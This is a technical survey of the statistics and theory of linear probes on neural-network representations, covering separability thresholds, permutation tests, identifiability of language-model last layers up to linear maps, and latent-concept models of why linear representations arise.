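In the plane, a straight line can separate three points under all eight possible labellings, four points under 14 of 16, and six points under 32 of 64.

BERT's smaller version produces vectors with 768 dimensions. A linear probe with a bias term can separate 769 such vectors under any labelling, including a random one. It can separate 1,538 vectors under exactly half of all labellings. The separable share drops abruptly around that point, from more than 99.9 per cent of labellings at 1,400 vectors to fewer than one in 10,000 at 1,700.

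Many experiments use so few examples relative to the number of dimensions that a linear probe can separate them however they are labeled. *Before the Choice* (2026) trained a probe on 2,625 examples in 5,376 dimensions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used 100 examples in 8,192 dimensions.

Separation also means that the maximum likelihood estimate, the w and b that minimise the training loss, has no finite value. Once a probe puts every training example on the correct side, doubling w and b makes all its probabilities more extreme and lowers the loss, so the loss approaches zero without reaching a minimum. An L2 penalty makes the estimate finite, but the length of w then depends on the strength of the penalty.

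Cover's result applies to labels that are unrelated to the points. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extended it to labels that follow a logistic model, for Gaussian vectors. For balanced labels with no signal, they recovered Cover's threshold of 0.5 dimensions per example, above which separation becomes almost certain as the data grow. A signal or an imbalance in the labels lowers the threshold. If 90 per cent of the labels are positive, it falls to 0.255, so a probe in 768 dimensions needs about 3,000 examples to avoid separation, twice as many as with balanced labels.

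### Why the classical test breaks down

The usual significance tests can be invalid even when the training data are not linearly separable. The likelihood-ratio test fits the probe with and without some of its weights and compares the two training losses. Under Wilks' theorem, if the removed weights are truly zero, twice the difference in total log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per removed weight. The theorem holds as the number of examples grows while the number of dimensions stays fixed.

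Sur, Chen and Candès (2017), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, tried the likelihood ratio test on pure noise, with 4,000 examples, 1,200 dimensions and coin-flip labels. The p-values from standard software should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but far too many were small. They proved that when the number of dimensions is a fixed fraction of the number of examples, the test statistic follows a chi-square distribution multiplied by a constant greater than one. In this experiment the constant is about 1.5, so a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent has a real rate of about 11 per cent. The Bartlett correction, the usual remedy for small samples, did not fix the problem.

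This happens because the number of weights grows with the data. Each extra weight lets the probe fit a little more noise, and with one weight for every few examples, these small errors never average out.

The fitted weights also become less accurate, even when the log-linear assumption is exactly true. Sur and Candès simulated 4,000 examples in 800 dimensions in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (2018), a ratio that is safe by common rules of thumb.

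| Quantity | Classical theory | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of fitted weights, relative to true weights | 1 | about 1.5 |
| Standard deviation of a weight whose true value is zero | 2.66 | 4.75 |
| Share of p-values below 5% when the true weight is zero | 5% | 10.8% |
| Share of p-values below 0.01% when the true weight is zero | 0.01% | 0.136% |

The inflated weights make the probe overconfident. Multiplying true log-odds of 2 by 1.5 turns a probability of 0.88 into 0.95. So calibration, one of the benefits of the assumption, requires many more examples than dimensions. Sur and Candès cite earlier work showing that Wilks' theorem holds if d^(3/2)/n shrinks to zero. For 768 dimensions, d^(3/2) is about 21,000. Because the condition describes a limit, it doesn't set an exact minimum, but it suggests that a few thousand labels are too few.

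They also derived corrections, including a rescaled test that produced p-values below 5 per cent almost exactly 5 per cent of the time in a setting with ten examples per dimension. These corrections are of limited use for probing because the theory assumes Gaussian vectors, although simulations with one other kind of data agreed with it, and requires data that a linear boundary cannot separate. It also covers tests of only a fixed number of weights, while probing usually requires testing whether all the weights are zero at once.

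### Held-out scores and shuffled labels

Testing the probe on new examples avoids these problems. If the representation holds no information about a balanced concept, the probe has a one-half chance of classifying each independent test example correctly, however many dimensions it has and however badly it overfitted. On 200 test examples, such a probe gets 113 or more right about 4 per cent of the time, so 56.5 per cent accuracy is significant at the 5 per cent level. With 2,000 test examples, 51.9 per cent accuracy is significant at the same level.

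Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, studied what an experimenter loses by testing a classifier's accuracy when the only question is whether two groups differ. For the Gaussian case above with S known, they found that testing held-out accuracy is as good as the best possible test up to a constant factor. For weak signals, their formulas imply that it needs about 2.5 times as many examples as the best test, partly because half of the data go into training.

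They also quote a formula for the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on limited data. The accuracies below come from applying it to 768 dimensions, with the classes as far apart as in the example with log-odds of 2x.

| Training examples per class | Expected accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 67.5% |
| 1,000 | 80.2% |
| 10,000 | 83.7% |
| Unlimited | 84.1% |

The representation and the concept are the same in every row, and the log-linear assumption is exactly true. If the signal were weaker, 100 examples per class could easily produce a score that a test would not distinguish from chance. *Before the Choice* shows the same effect in a language model, where one control score rose from 0.394 to 0.621 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 421 to 852. Before treating a chance score as evidence that a concept is absent, an experimenter should therefore check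 that the probe, given the same amount of data, can find a concept known to be present.

The coin-flip calculation fails when the test examples are not independent, when cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing, or when the experimenter picks the best of many layers. A permutation test handles these cases. The experimenter shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure and records the score, then does this many times. If B is the number of shuffles, the p-value is

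p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + B)

Golland and Fischl used permutation tests on classifiers of medical scans, which also combine many dimensions with few examples. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe label shuffling as a test of whether a classifier has found real class structure in the data. Because the labels are shuffled example by example, nothing the probe memorises should carry over to the test set. Hewitt and Liang's control task instead gives every occurrence of a word the same random tag, so the probe can memorise tags that do carry over.

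Ramdas and colleagues compare two ways of shuffling labels. One shuffles only the test labels and keeps the trained classifier fixed. The other shuffles all the labels and trains a new classifier each time. They prefer the second because it tests whether any classifier trained in this way could beat chance. Jalal-Kamali used it for the 100 examples in 8,192 dimensions, which were prompts to Llama 3.3 70B. The probe had to predict from the activations at the end of a prompt whether the model would ask for clarification instead of answering. The best layer reached 0.866 in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes). Its score beat all 200 shuffled runs, which gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005. The result was convincing even though the training data were perfectly separated, because only held-out scores counted.

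Choosing the best layer raises scores even when the labels mean nothing. In the study of medical questions, probes trained on shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, but the best single layer reached 0.622. The real labels gave between 0.710 and 0.770, so the finding holds, but a real score of 0.62 would have meant little. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw benchmark questions in training, accounts for this by taking the maximum over layers again after every shuffle. It fits its probes with a linear formula, so their predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. This matrix is computed only once per layer and data split, so a thousand shuffles take seconds, whereas logistic regression would have to be refitted after each shuffle.

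The spread of the shuffled scores can matter as much as their average. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) probed a model of brain recordings for differences between groups of people. The AUROC for telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia was 0.670, where chance is 0.5. Scores with shuffled labels had a standard deviation of 0.106, and nine of 100 were at least as high as the real one, so p was 0.099. For telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, the AUROC was 0.860, and no shuffled run matched it. The experimenters shuffled labels between participants because recordings from one person are not independent.

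A small p-value rules out only chance as an explanation. Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on a much smaller Llama model that had produced none of the responses, and the probe reached 0.72. Some of the signal therefore came from the prompts, and shuffling the labels could not have revealed that.

### When is the probe's direction stable?

A significant score shows that some direction predicts the concept. It does not show that another sample of data would lead to the same direction, which matters to anyone who wants to interpret w. Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, gives a sufficient condition for stability. It starts from the matrix

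Γ = E[hhᵀ]

whose eigenvectors are the directions along which the representations are largest on average, with the squared size along each as its eigenvalue. Huang's probe uses only the top k of these directions. Let gap be the difference between the k-th and the next eigenvalue, and let Δ be the error in estimating Γ from a sample, measured by its largest effect on any unit vector. Then the angle Θ between the estimated and the true subspace satisfies

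sin Θ ≤ Δ / gap

If Δ is smaller than the gap, the subspace is stable. If we also assume that few inputs lie close to the decision boundary, the probe's answers are stable too. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to log d / gap², so halving the gap quadruples the number of examples, while doubling the number of dimensions, d, adds few. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 examples, Huang found that every measured angle stayed within the bound. Extreme values made Γ harder to estimate, and clipping them helped.

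The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Huang tested it only on synthetic data. A more basic limitation is that it is useful only when the concept lies along the directions of largest activation. The formula for Γ does not include the label, although Huang describes Γ as capturing how the representation aligns with the label. Take the activation with means ±1 and variance 1, and add an independent one with mean 0 and variance 9 that has nothing to do with the concept. The eigenvalues are 2 and 9. With k = 1, the gap is 7 and the subspace is very stable, but it contains only the irrelevant activation, so a probe confined to it does no better than chance. An ordinary linear probe would give the irrelevant activation a weight of zero and reach 84 per cent accuracy.

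Estimating S in the Gaussian formula w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) is another source of instability. In 8,192 dimensions, S has about 34 million separate entries, far too many to estimate from 100 examples. A common alternative is to ignore S and use the difference between the class means, which gives the correct direction if the noise is equally large in every direction, but not in general. Jalal-Kamali compared this with a ridge-regularised direction by fitting each on one half of the prompts and then on the other. Both methods separated the classes well in the unseen half, with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.96 for the difference of means and 0.96 and 0.91 for ridge. But the two ridge directions were very different, with a cosine similarity of only 0.29, compared with 0.82 for the difference of means (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

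## What does a log-linear output layer determine about a model's representation?

The log-linear assumption can be false for a concept that people have labelled, but it is always true of a language model's own next-token probabilities. Write f(x) for the last-layer representation of a text x. Write g(y) for the unembedding of a token y, the vector that the output layer multiplies with f(x) to score that token. The probability that the model gives to y as the next token is

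p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The log-odds of y against another token y₀ are f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), which is linear in f(x). Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, list GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers among the models with this form.

Many different networks can produce the same probabilities. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output. The last representation isn't unique either. For any invertible matrix A, one can replace every f(x) with Af(x) and every g(y) with (A⁻¹)ᵀg(y), and the scores stay the same:

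(Af(x)) · ((A⁻¹)ᵀg(y)) = f(x)·g(y)

Roeder and colleagues proved that, under one further condition, if two models have representations of the same size and give identical output distributions, their last-layer representations differ only by an invertible linear map. Statisticians call such a representation identifiable up to a linear map.

### The proof

Take two models with d-dimensional representations f and f′ and unembeddings g and g′. Suppose that they give every token the same probability after every text. Choose any token y₀ as a pivot. The log-odds of each token y against the pivot must agree, and the sums in the denominators cancel:

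f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

There is one such equation for each token. Pick d tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a d × d matrix L. Build L′ from the same tokens in the other model. The d equations then become

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

Since the columns of L are independent, L has an inverse, and

f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

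The matrix A is the same for every text. If the vectors f(x) span all d dimensions, A must have rank d, so it is invertible. Substituting back gives the matching result for the unembeddings, g(y) − g(y₀) = (A⁻¹)ᵀ(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

The proof assumes the diversity condition, which requires the representations and the differences between unembeddings to each span the whole d-dimensional space. The differences can do so only if there are at least d + 1 tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, so its vocabulary is easily large enough. An image classifier with ten categories and a 512-dimensional final layer cannot meet the condition.

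### What this means for a linear probe

If the probe w·f(x) + b recovers a concept in one model, substituting f(x) = Af′(x) gives (Aᵀw)·f′(x) + b, a linear probe on the other model that gives each text the same score as the original probe. The concept is therefore linearly decodable from the last layer of both models or of neither.

The diversity condition also gives a more direct explanation. Because the unembedding differences span the space, any weight vector w is a weighted sum of them, with some coefficients cᵢ. The probe's score is then

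w·f(x) + b = Σ cᵢ log [p(yᵢ | x) / p(y₀ | x)] + b

The score of every linear probe on the last layer is a weighted sum of token log-odds. Someone who had the exact output probabilities and knew the sum's coefficients could compute the score without seeing any activations.

Two models with the same output distribution can have representations that differ by a linear map. This map can stretch and shear the space, so the models can differ in the distances between representations, the angle between two probe directions and which activation has the largest probe weight. They can also differ in the score of an L2-regularised probe trained on few examples, because the penalty depends on the length of the probe's weight vector w, which the map can change.

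### Early experiments

No two separately trained networks have exactly the same outputs, so Roeder and colleagues tested in 2020 how close the networks' representations come to being linearly related. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each representation, along which the values correlate as strongly as possible. If an invertible linear map connects the two representations, the average correlation is 1.

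They began with a simulation that met all the theorem's conditions, with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations. Two networks with different random starting weights reached the maximum correlation after about 4,000 training steps. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to match the top of an image with its bottom. The networks' representations became more alike with more training, more data and wider layers.

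Their largest comparison used four sizes of GPT-2 and about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were much more strongly correlated across models than any of the three earlier layers compared. This fits a theorem about the last layer, although the theorem does not strictly apply because the models differ in both their outputs and their numbers of dimensions.

### Activations that do not affect the output

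*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) describes what equivalent models share when the diversity condition fails. A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Model A has two activations, and its only tokens are "yes", with unembedding (1, 0), and "no", with unembedding (−1, 0). The log-odds of "yes" are therefore twice the first activation, u. The second activation records how formal the text is, from 0 to 3, and has no effect on the output. A text counts as formal at level 2 or 3. Model B is the same as A except that it stores the four levels in a different order.

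| Formality level | Formal? | Representation in A | Representation in B | Log-odds of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | (u, 0) | (u, 1) | 2u |
| 1 | no | (u, 1) | (u, 2) | 2u |
| 2 | yes | (u, 2) | (u, 0) | 2u |
| 3 | yes | (u, 3) | (u, 3) | 2u |

The models give identical probabilities after every text. In model A, a linear probe that subtracts 1.5 from the second activation labels every text correctly. In model B, the second activation is 0 or 3 for formal texts and in between for informal ones. As in the earlier weather example, no linear probe can separate both ends from the middle, but a probe that also receives the square of the second activation can. If the four levels are equally common and unrelated to u, the V-information for linear probes is one bit in model A and zero in model B.

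To describe the general case, Marconato and colleagues separate the part of the representation that affects the output from the part that does not. Let F be the space that the representations span and G the space that the unembedding differences span. Write P_F and P_G for the orthogonal projections onto these spaces, and g₀(y) for g(y) − g(y₀). Projecting f(x) onto F leaves it unchanged, as does projecting g₀(y) onto G, so

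f(x)·g₀(y) = f(x)ᵀ P_F P_G g₀(y)

Only part of each vector contributes to this product. For a representation, that part is its projection onto a subspace M, the image of P_F P_G. For an unembedding difference, it is the projection onto a subspace N, the set of vectors perpendicular to everything that P_F P_G sends to zero. M and N have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity.

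They proved that two models have the same output distribution if and only if the models are "extended-linearly equivalent". This means that the models have the same effective complexity, and that one invertible linear map connects their representations within M and another connects their unembedding differences within N. Together, the two maps must preserve the dot products between representations and unembedding differences.

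Unlike the earlier theorem, this one covers models with different numbers of dimensions. In the formality example, M is the first axis and the effective complexity is 1. A third model with u as its only activation would be equivalent to both A and B. When two models with the same number of dimensions meet the diversity condition, M and N are each the whole space, and the theorem reduces to Roeder and colleagues' result.

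Equivalent models can differ in any way outside M, but real models may not differ much there. Researchers often plot representations along the few directions in which they vary most, and large distortions outside M would dominate such plots. Marconato and colleagues point out that published plots often show parallel lines between related pairs of words, which suggests that the distortions are small. Their theorem doesn't explain why. The models may meet the diversity condition, or the architecture and training method may favour solutions with small distortions.

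### Using the model's own answer as the label

Marconato and colleagues wanted a definition of linear probing that depends only on the model, without labels from people. They use the model's own answer to a question as the concept. Let s be a text, q a question such as "Is the text written in English?" and Y a set of answers such as "yes" and "no". Write p(y | s, q; Y) for the probability of answer y when the question follows the text, rescaled so that the probabilities of the answers in Y sum to one. The model can be linearly probed for q on Y if there are weights w_y and constants b_y such that, for every text s and every answer y in Y,

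exp(w_y·f(s) + b_y) / Σ exp(w_y′·f(s) + b_y′) = p(y | s, q; Y)

where the sum runs over the answers y′ in Y. This is the log-linear assumption with the model's answer in place of a human label. The probe receives the representation of the text alone and has to predict how the model would answer if the question came next.

A model has this property if adding the question changes the representation by a fixed linear map plus a constant vector:

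f(s, q) = A_q f(s) + a_q

Marconato and colleagues call this relational linearity, and they require it only in the directions that matter for the answers. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" after the question are then

f(s, q)·(g(yes) − g(no)) = [A_qᵀ(g(yes) − g(no))]·f(s) + a_q·(g(yes) − g(no))

The right-hand side is a linear probe on f(s), with the weights in square brackets and the last term as its constant.

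The paper's main theorem is that relational linearity holds either in all models with a given output distribution or in none of them. The theorem requires the answer directions to lie in N and the directions of f(s) that A_q uses to lie in M. The diversity condition guarantees both. The same all-or-none result then follows for linear probing.

The formality example violates the condition on M. Suppose both models are given a text of formality level k, followed by "Is this text formal?", and answer "yes" with log-odds of 2k − 3. In model A, the second activation equals k, so the log-odds are linear in it. In model B, second activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to log-odds of 1, −3, −1 and 3, which no linear function fits. The two models behave identically, even when asked about formality, but a linear probe can recover formality only from model A.

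Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested how close Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B come to having this property. They gave each model a sentence with an instruction, such as to identify its tense, and recorded the probabilities of the allowed answers. They then trained a linear probe on the representation of the sentence alone to reproduce those probabilities. For tense, using the last layer's representation, the average KL divergence between the probe's probabilities and the model's was about 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma, where 0 would be a perfect match.

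At a middle layer, the probes predicted Llama's and Gemma's most likely answers about tense and truth with F1 scores of about 0.9 or more. On identifying which of 20 languages a sentence was in, they scored 0.98 for Llama but only 0.62 for Gemma. Since the two models have different output distributions, these results show how common the property is but do not test the all-or-none theorem.

A model can have the property while giving wrong answers. Llama was no better at telling opinions from facts than always choosing the most common label (F1 of 0.63 against 0.64), but a probe predicted its answers with a score of 0.88. The property can also be trivial. Gemma's probabilities for "opinion" and "fact" were nearly the same for every sentence, and a probe with zero weights can match a constant answer. Valer and colleagues therefore also measure how much a model's answers vary between sentences.

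### Which kinds of probe work in any coordinates?

Lee and Kondor use the freedom in the last layer to argue for particular kinds of probe. Many output layers add a constant to each token's score. Adding the same vector to every representation doesn't change the output if these constants change to compensate. So, under spanning conditions like those above, the last-layer representations of two equivalent models match up to an invertible affine map.

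Since neither model's coordinates are more correct than the other's, Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should work equally well in both. If p(h) is in the family, then p(Ah + c) should be too, for every invertible matrix A and every vector c. They also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, meaning all weighted sums of some finite list of functions. They prove that the only families of continuous functions meeting both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, apart from the family containing only zero. Degree 0 gives constants, and degree 1 gives linear probes.

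For a single activation x, replacing x with ax + c in x² gives a²x² + 2acx + c², which is still a polynomial of degree 2. A family that contains x² must also contain the lower powers, because (x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1. But a family that contains sin(x) must also contain sin(2x), sin(3x) and so on. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so no finite list of functions is enough.

This argument against MLP probes is weaker than it may seem, because an MLP's first step is itself an affine map, so an MLP of a given size can absorb any affine change of coordinates. The theorem excludes MLPs of a fixed size because they don't form a linear space. The sum of two MLPs with ten hidden units each generally needs twenty. The theorem does give a good reason to avoid probes limited to a few chosen activations. Lee and Kondor fitted quadratic probes to synthetic data with 64 dimensions and then changed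 the coordinates. They could convert a full quadratic probe exactly, to within about 10⁻¹¹, but a probe limited to the 50 terms that had been best in the old coordinates fell to an R² of −18.3.

Their main test of degree 2 was grammatical agreement. If +1 stands for singular and −1 for plural, a subject and a verb agree when the product of their numbers is +1. A linear function of the two numbers cannot express this. On a synthetic version of the task, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501 and a quadratic probe had 1.000.

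For the real version, Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes on individual words in three sizes of the language model Pythia. They applied all 30 to a subject and to a verb, which gave a list s of 60 scores, and trained another predictor to tell from s whether the two words agreed. The structured degree-2 predictor multiplies two weighted sums and adds a linear part:

(v₁·s + b₁)(v₂·s + b₂) + r·s + c

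| Model | Linear (AUROC) | Full quadratic | Structured degree 2 | Gain over linear (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 |

The full quadratic predictor did worse than the structured one because it overfitted. It has 1,891 coefficients, while the structured one has fewer than 200, and its AUROC on the training data was at least 0.995. Lee and Kondor chose agreement because it is a product by construction, so we can't infer from the gain how often a linear probe would miss other concepts.

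### Earlier layers and different vocabularies

None of these theorems covers the layers before the last one. In a sufficiently flexible network, one layer could apply an invertible nonlinear function to its usual output, and the next layer could undo it. The network's final output would stay the same, but a concept that was linearly decodable between the two layers might no longer be. Lee and Kondor suggest that middle layers may allow non-affine changes of coordinates, in which case other families of probes might suit them better.

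The proofs also compare the log-odds of the same tokens in both models, so the models need a shared vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues expect a similar result for the tokens that two vocabularies share, but have not proved it. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports a pattern that fits both limits. It found that different language models were linearly compatible only in their last one or two layers, and that success depended on how compatible their tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) were.

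A few concepts may transfer between models even when whole representations do not. Lee and Kondor trained linear probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and used unlabelled texts to fit a linear map between its activations and those of Mistral-7B, a model from another family. The map covered only the directions that the probes used, and they used no labels for Mistral. The AUROC for sentiment hardly changed (0.975 in Qwen and 0.972 in Mistral), but it fell from 0.976 to 0.926 for toxicity and from 0.974 to 0.669 for jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training).

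### When the outputs are close but not identical

Two models with enough capacity, both trained perfectly on the same data, would have the same output distribution. In practice this never happens, because training stops early and the number of dimensions limits which distributions a model can express. The exponential in the output formula also gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability, including strings nobody would ever write. The theorems would be more useful if models with nearly the same outputs always had nearly the same representations, up to a linear map.

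Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have output distributions arbitrarily close in KL divergence and still have dissimilar representations. They start from a model in which each input's representation is closer in angle to the unembedding of its correct label than to any other unembedding. To build a second model, they shuffle the unembeddings among the labels and move each cluster of representations along with its label. Each representation keeps its angle to the correct label's unembedding, but the labels have different neighbours. They then lengthen all the unembeddings in both models. Both models assign nearly all the probability to the same labels, so the divergence between them shrinks towards zero, but their representations don't change and so remain dissimilar.

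| Length of unembeddings | KL divergence | Average canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

KL divergence weights each label by its probability, but the position of a representation depends on the log-odds of all labels, including very unlikely ones. Suppose two classifiers both give "truck" a probability close to 1 for the same picture. The first gives "automobile" a probability of one in a million and "ship" one in a billion, and the second swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.000007, but the log-odds of "automobile" against "ship" are 6.9 in the first and −6.9 in the second.

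Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement when they trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one model, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the average canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the two models was above 1.1, so this is evidence about models that perform equally well, not about models with nearly identical outputs. In simulations, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the problem may be smaller in large models.

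Other measures of closeness do give a guarantee. Lee and Kondor proved that if two models' output scores nearly agree, a linear map approximately relates their representations, with an error that depends on the output matrix. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about probes using the squared logit distance, D². A logit is a token's score before the softmax. To compute D², the paper shifts each model's logits to average zero for each input, sums the squared differences between the two models' logits over all tokens, and averages these sums over inputs.

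The guarantee follows from the fact that a last-layer linear probe is a weighted sum of logits. Suppose a concept's probabilities are exactly log-linear in one model's representation, and let C be the matrix that turns the logits into the probe's scores. Applying C to the other model's logits gives a linear probe on that model. Its scores differ from the originals by at most ‖C‖ times the difference in logits, where ‖C‖ is the most that C can stretch any vector. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that for the best linear probe on the other model,

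KL(concept's probabilities ‖ probe's probabilities) ≤ ½ ‖C‖² D²

A small KL divergence between the two models' outputs implies a small logit distance only if no probability is too close to zero. If every probability in both models is at least τ, then

D² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence between the outputs

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000. The factor multiplying the divergence is at least 23 million, so the bound is almost uninformative for real language models.

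They tested the difference with distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. The teacher classified synthetic pictures of birds into 33 species. It had also learned a linearly decodable representation of an attribute of each bird, such as crest colour. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher's species probabilities. Others minimised the squared or absolute differences between their logits and the teacher's.

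| Network | Species accuracy | Linear probe accuracy on attributes | Average canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The students trained with KL divergence were slightly better than the teacher at naming species, but linear probes for attributes scored barely above the chance level of 0.03 on them. Nielsen and colleagues trained only linear probes, so they could not tell whether these students had lost the attributes or stored them nonlinearly. They have not yet repeated the experiment with language models. Ordinary language-model training minimises cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so two language models with almost the same loss could differ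 in the same way.

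## When should a human concept be linearly recoverable from a language model?

Under the diversity condition, two language models with the same output distribution have the same linearly decodable concepts in their last layers, but this gives no reason to expect any particular human concept to be among them. Every last-layer probe score is a weighted sum of token log-odds, so a concept is linearly decodable only if some such sum varies with it. Whether such a sum exists depends on how the concept affects what people write.

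Several research groups have therefore added the assumption that concepts such as language, tense and sentiment are latent (not directly observed) variables that generate both the context and the next token.

### Pairs that differ in one concept

Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, define linear concepts through counterfactual pairs, which differ in one concept and nothing else. "King" and "queen" are a pair for gender, and so are "man" and "woman". Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, adapt the definition as follows. A binary concept has a linear representation among the unembeddings if there is one direction u such that every pair's difference is a positive multiple of it:

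g(queen) − g(king) = αu, g(woman) − g(man) = α′u, and so on

The link to linear probes follows from the output formula:

log [p(queen | x) / p(king | x)] = f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)) = α u·f(x)

A single linear probe with weights u therefore gives the log-odds of the female word in every pair, up to a positive factor. Park and colleagues connected their definition to both probes and interventions on the model's output, and found such directions in LLaMA-2.

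The concept in this formula is a property of the next word. "This text is in French" and "the next word will be in French" are usually both true or both false, so a probe for one can be used for the other. Other properties of a text, such as its author's age, may not correspond to any pairs of next words.

Equivalent models can differ in the angles between directions, so Park and colleagues also propose a "causal inner product". *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes it as a way of measuring angles that makes two concepts perpendicular if people can change one without affecting the other. Partly for such reasons, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, each with a different criterion for when two representations are the same.

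### A model of how text arises

Counterfactual pairs describe linear concepts without explaining why a model would have any. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer an explanation. They call the concept variables c₁, c₂ and so on, each with a finite number of values, and let them depend on one another in any way. A configuration c is one complete list of values, such as (French, past tense, negative). Each configuration generates a context x and a next token y independently:

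p(x, y) = Σ_c p(c) p(x | c) p(y | c)

Once the configuration is known, the exact wording of the context gives no further information about the next token. The configuration must therefore include everything in the context that affects the next token, even a name from a page earlier, which is far more than people would normally list as concepts.

Liu and colleagues also assume that the model has learned the true probabilities. By Bayes' rule, every configuration that is possible given x and y then satisfies

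log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y)

The left side is the same for every configuration, so one can average the right side over configurations, using p(c | y) as the weights. Replacing the left side with the softmax formula gives

f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x) = Σ_c p(c | y) log p(c | x) + b(y) − r(x, y)

where Z(x) is the sum in the softmax denominator. The term b(y) is the average of log p(y | c), which does not depend on the context. The remainder r(x, y) is the average of log p(c | x, y).

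As in the proof for two models, one can now subtract the equation for a pivot token y₀, combine d such equations and invert L, the matrix of unembedding differences. Let M have one row per token and one column per configuration, with entries p(c | y) − p(c | y₀). The result is

f(x) = A [log p(c | x)]_c + b − (Lᵀ)⁻¹r(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹M

Here [log p(c | x)]_c lists the log posterior of each configuration, and r(x) lists the differences between the remainders. If the last term is negligible, the representation is a linear function of the log posteriors, plus a constant.

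### When is the remainder negligible?

The remainder is exactly zero if each token can occur under only one configuration. Suppose formality is the only concept, "therefore" occurs only in formal texts, and "so" occurs only in informal ones. The log-odds of "therefore" against "so" then equal the log-odds that the text is formal, plus a constant.

Most words are less informative. Suppose instead that the next token is either "therefore" or "so", and that "therefore" has probability 0.9 in formal texts and 0.1 in informal ones.

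| Probability that the text is formal | Log-odds of "formal" | Log-odds of "therefore" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 2.19 |

The log-odds of the token never exceed 2.20, however certain the formality is. In a model with these two tokens and a one-dimensional representation, a linear probe would still rank texts correctly by formality. But the probe's log-odds would be a linear function of the last column, so it could not give the right probability for every text.

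Liu and colleagues use three quantities to bound the remainder. The first, ε, is the doubt about the configuration that remains after seeing both the context and the next token. The second is the total variation distance between p(c | y) and p(c | y₀), which is half the sum of their absolute differences. The third, δ, is the most that log p(c | x, y) can change when one of the chosen tokens replaces another. The difference between two remainders is then at most about

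2 × total variation × |log ε| + δ

The total-variation condition requires the distance to shrink faster than 1/|log ε| as ε approaches zero. The coverage condition bounds the third quantity, and δ also approaches zero in the theorem. When both conditions hold, the remainder disappears in the limit.

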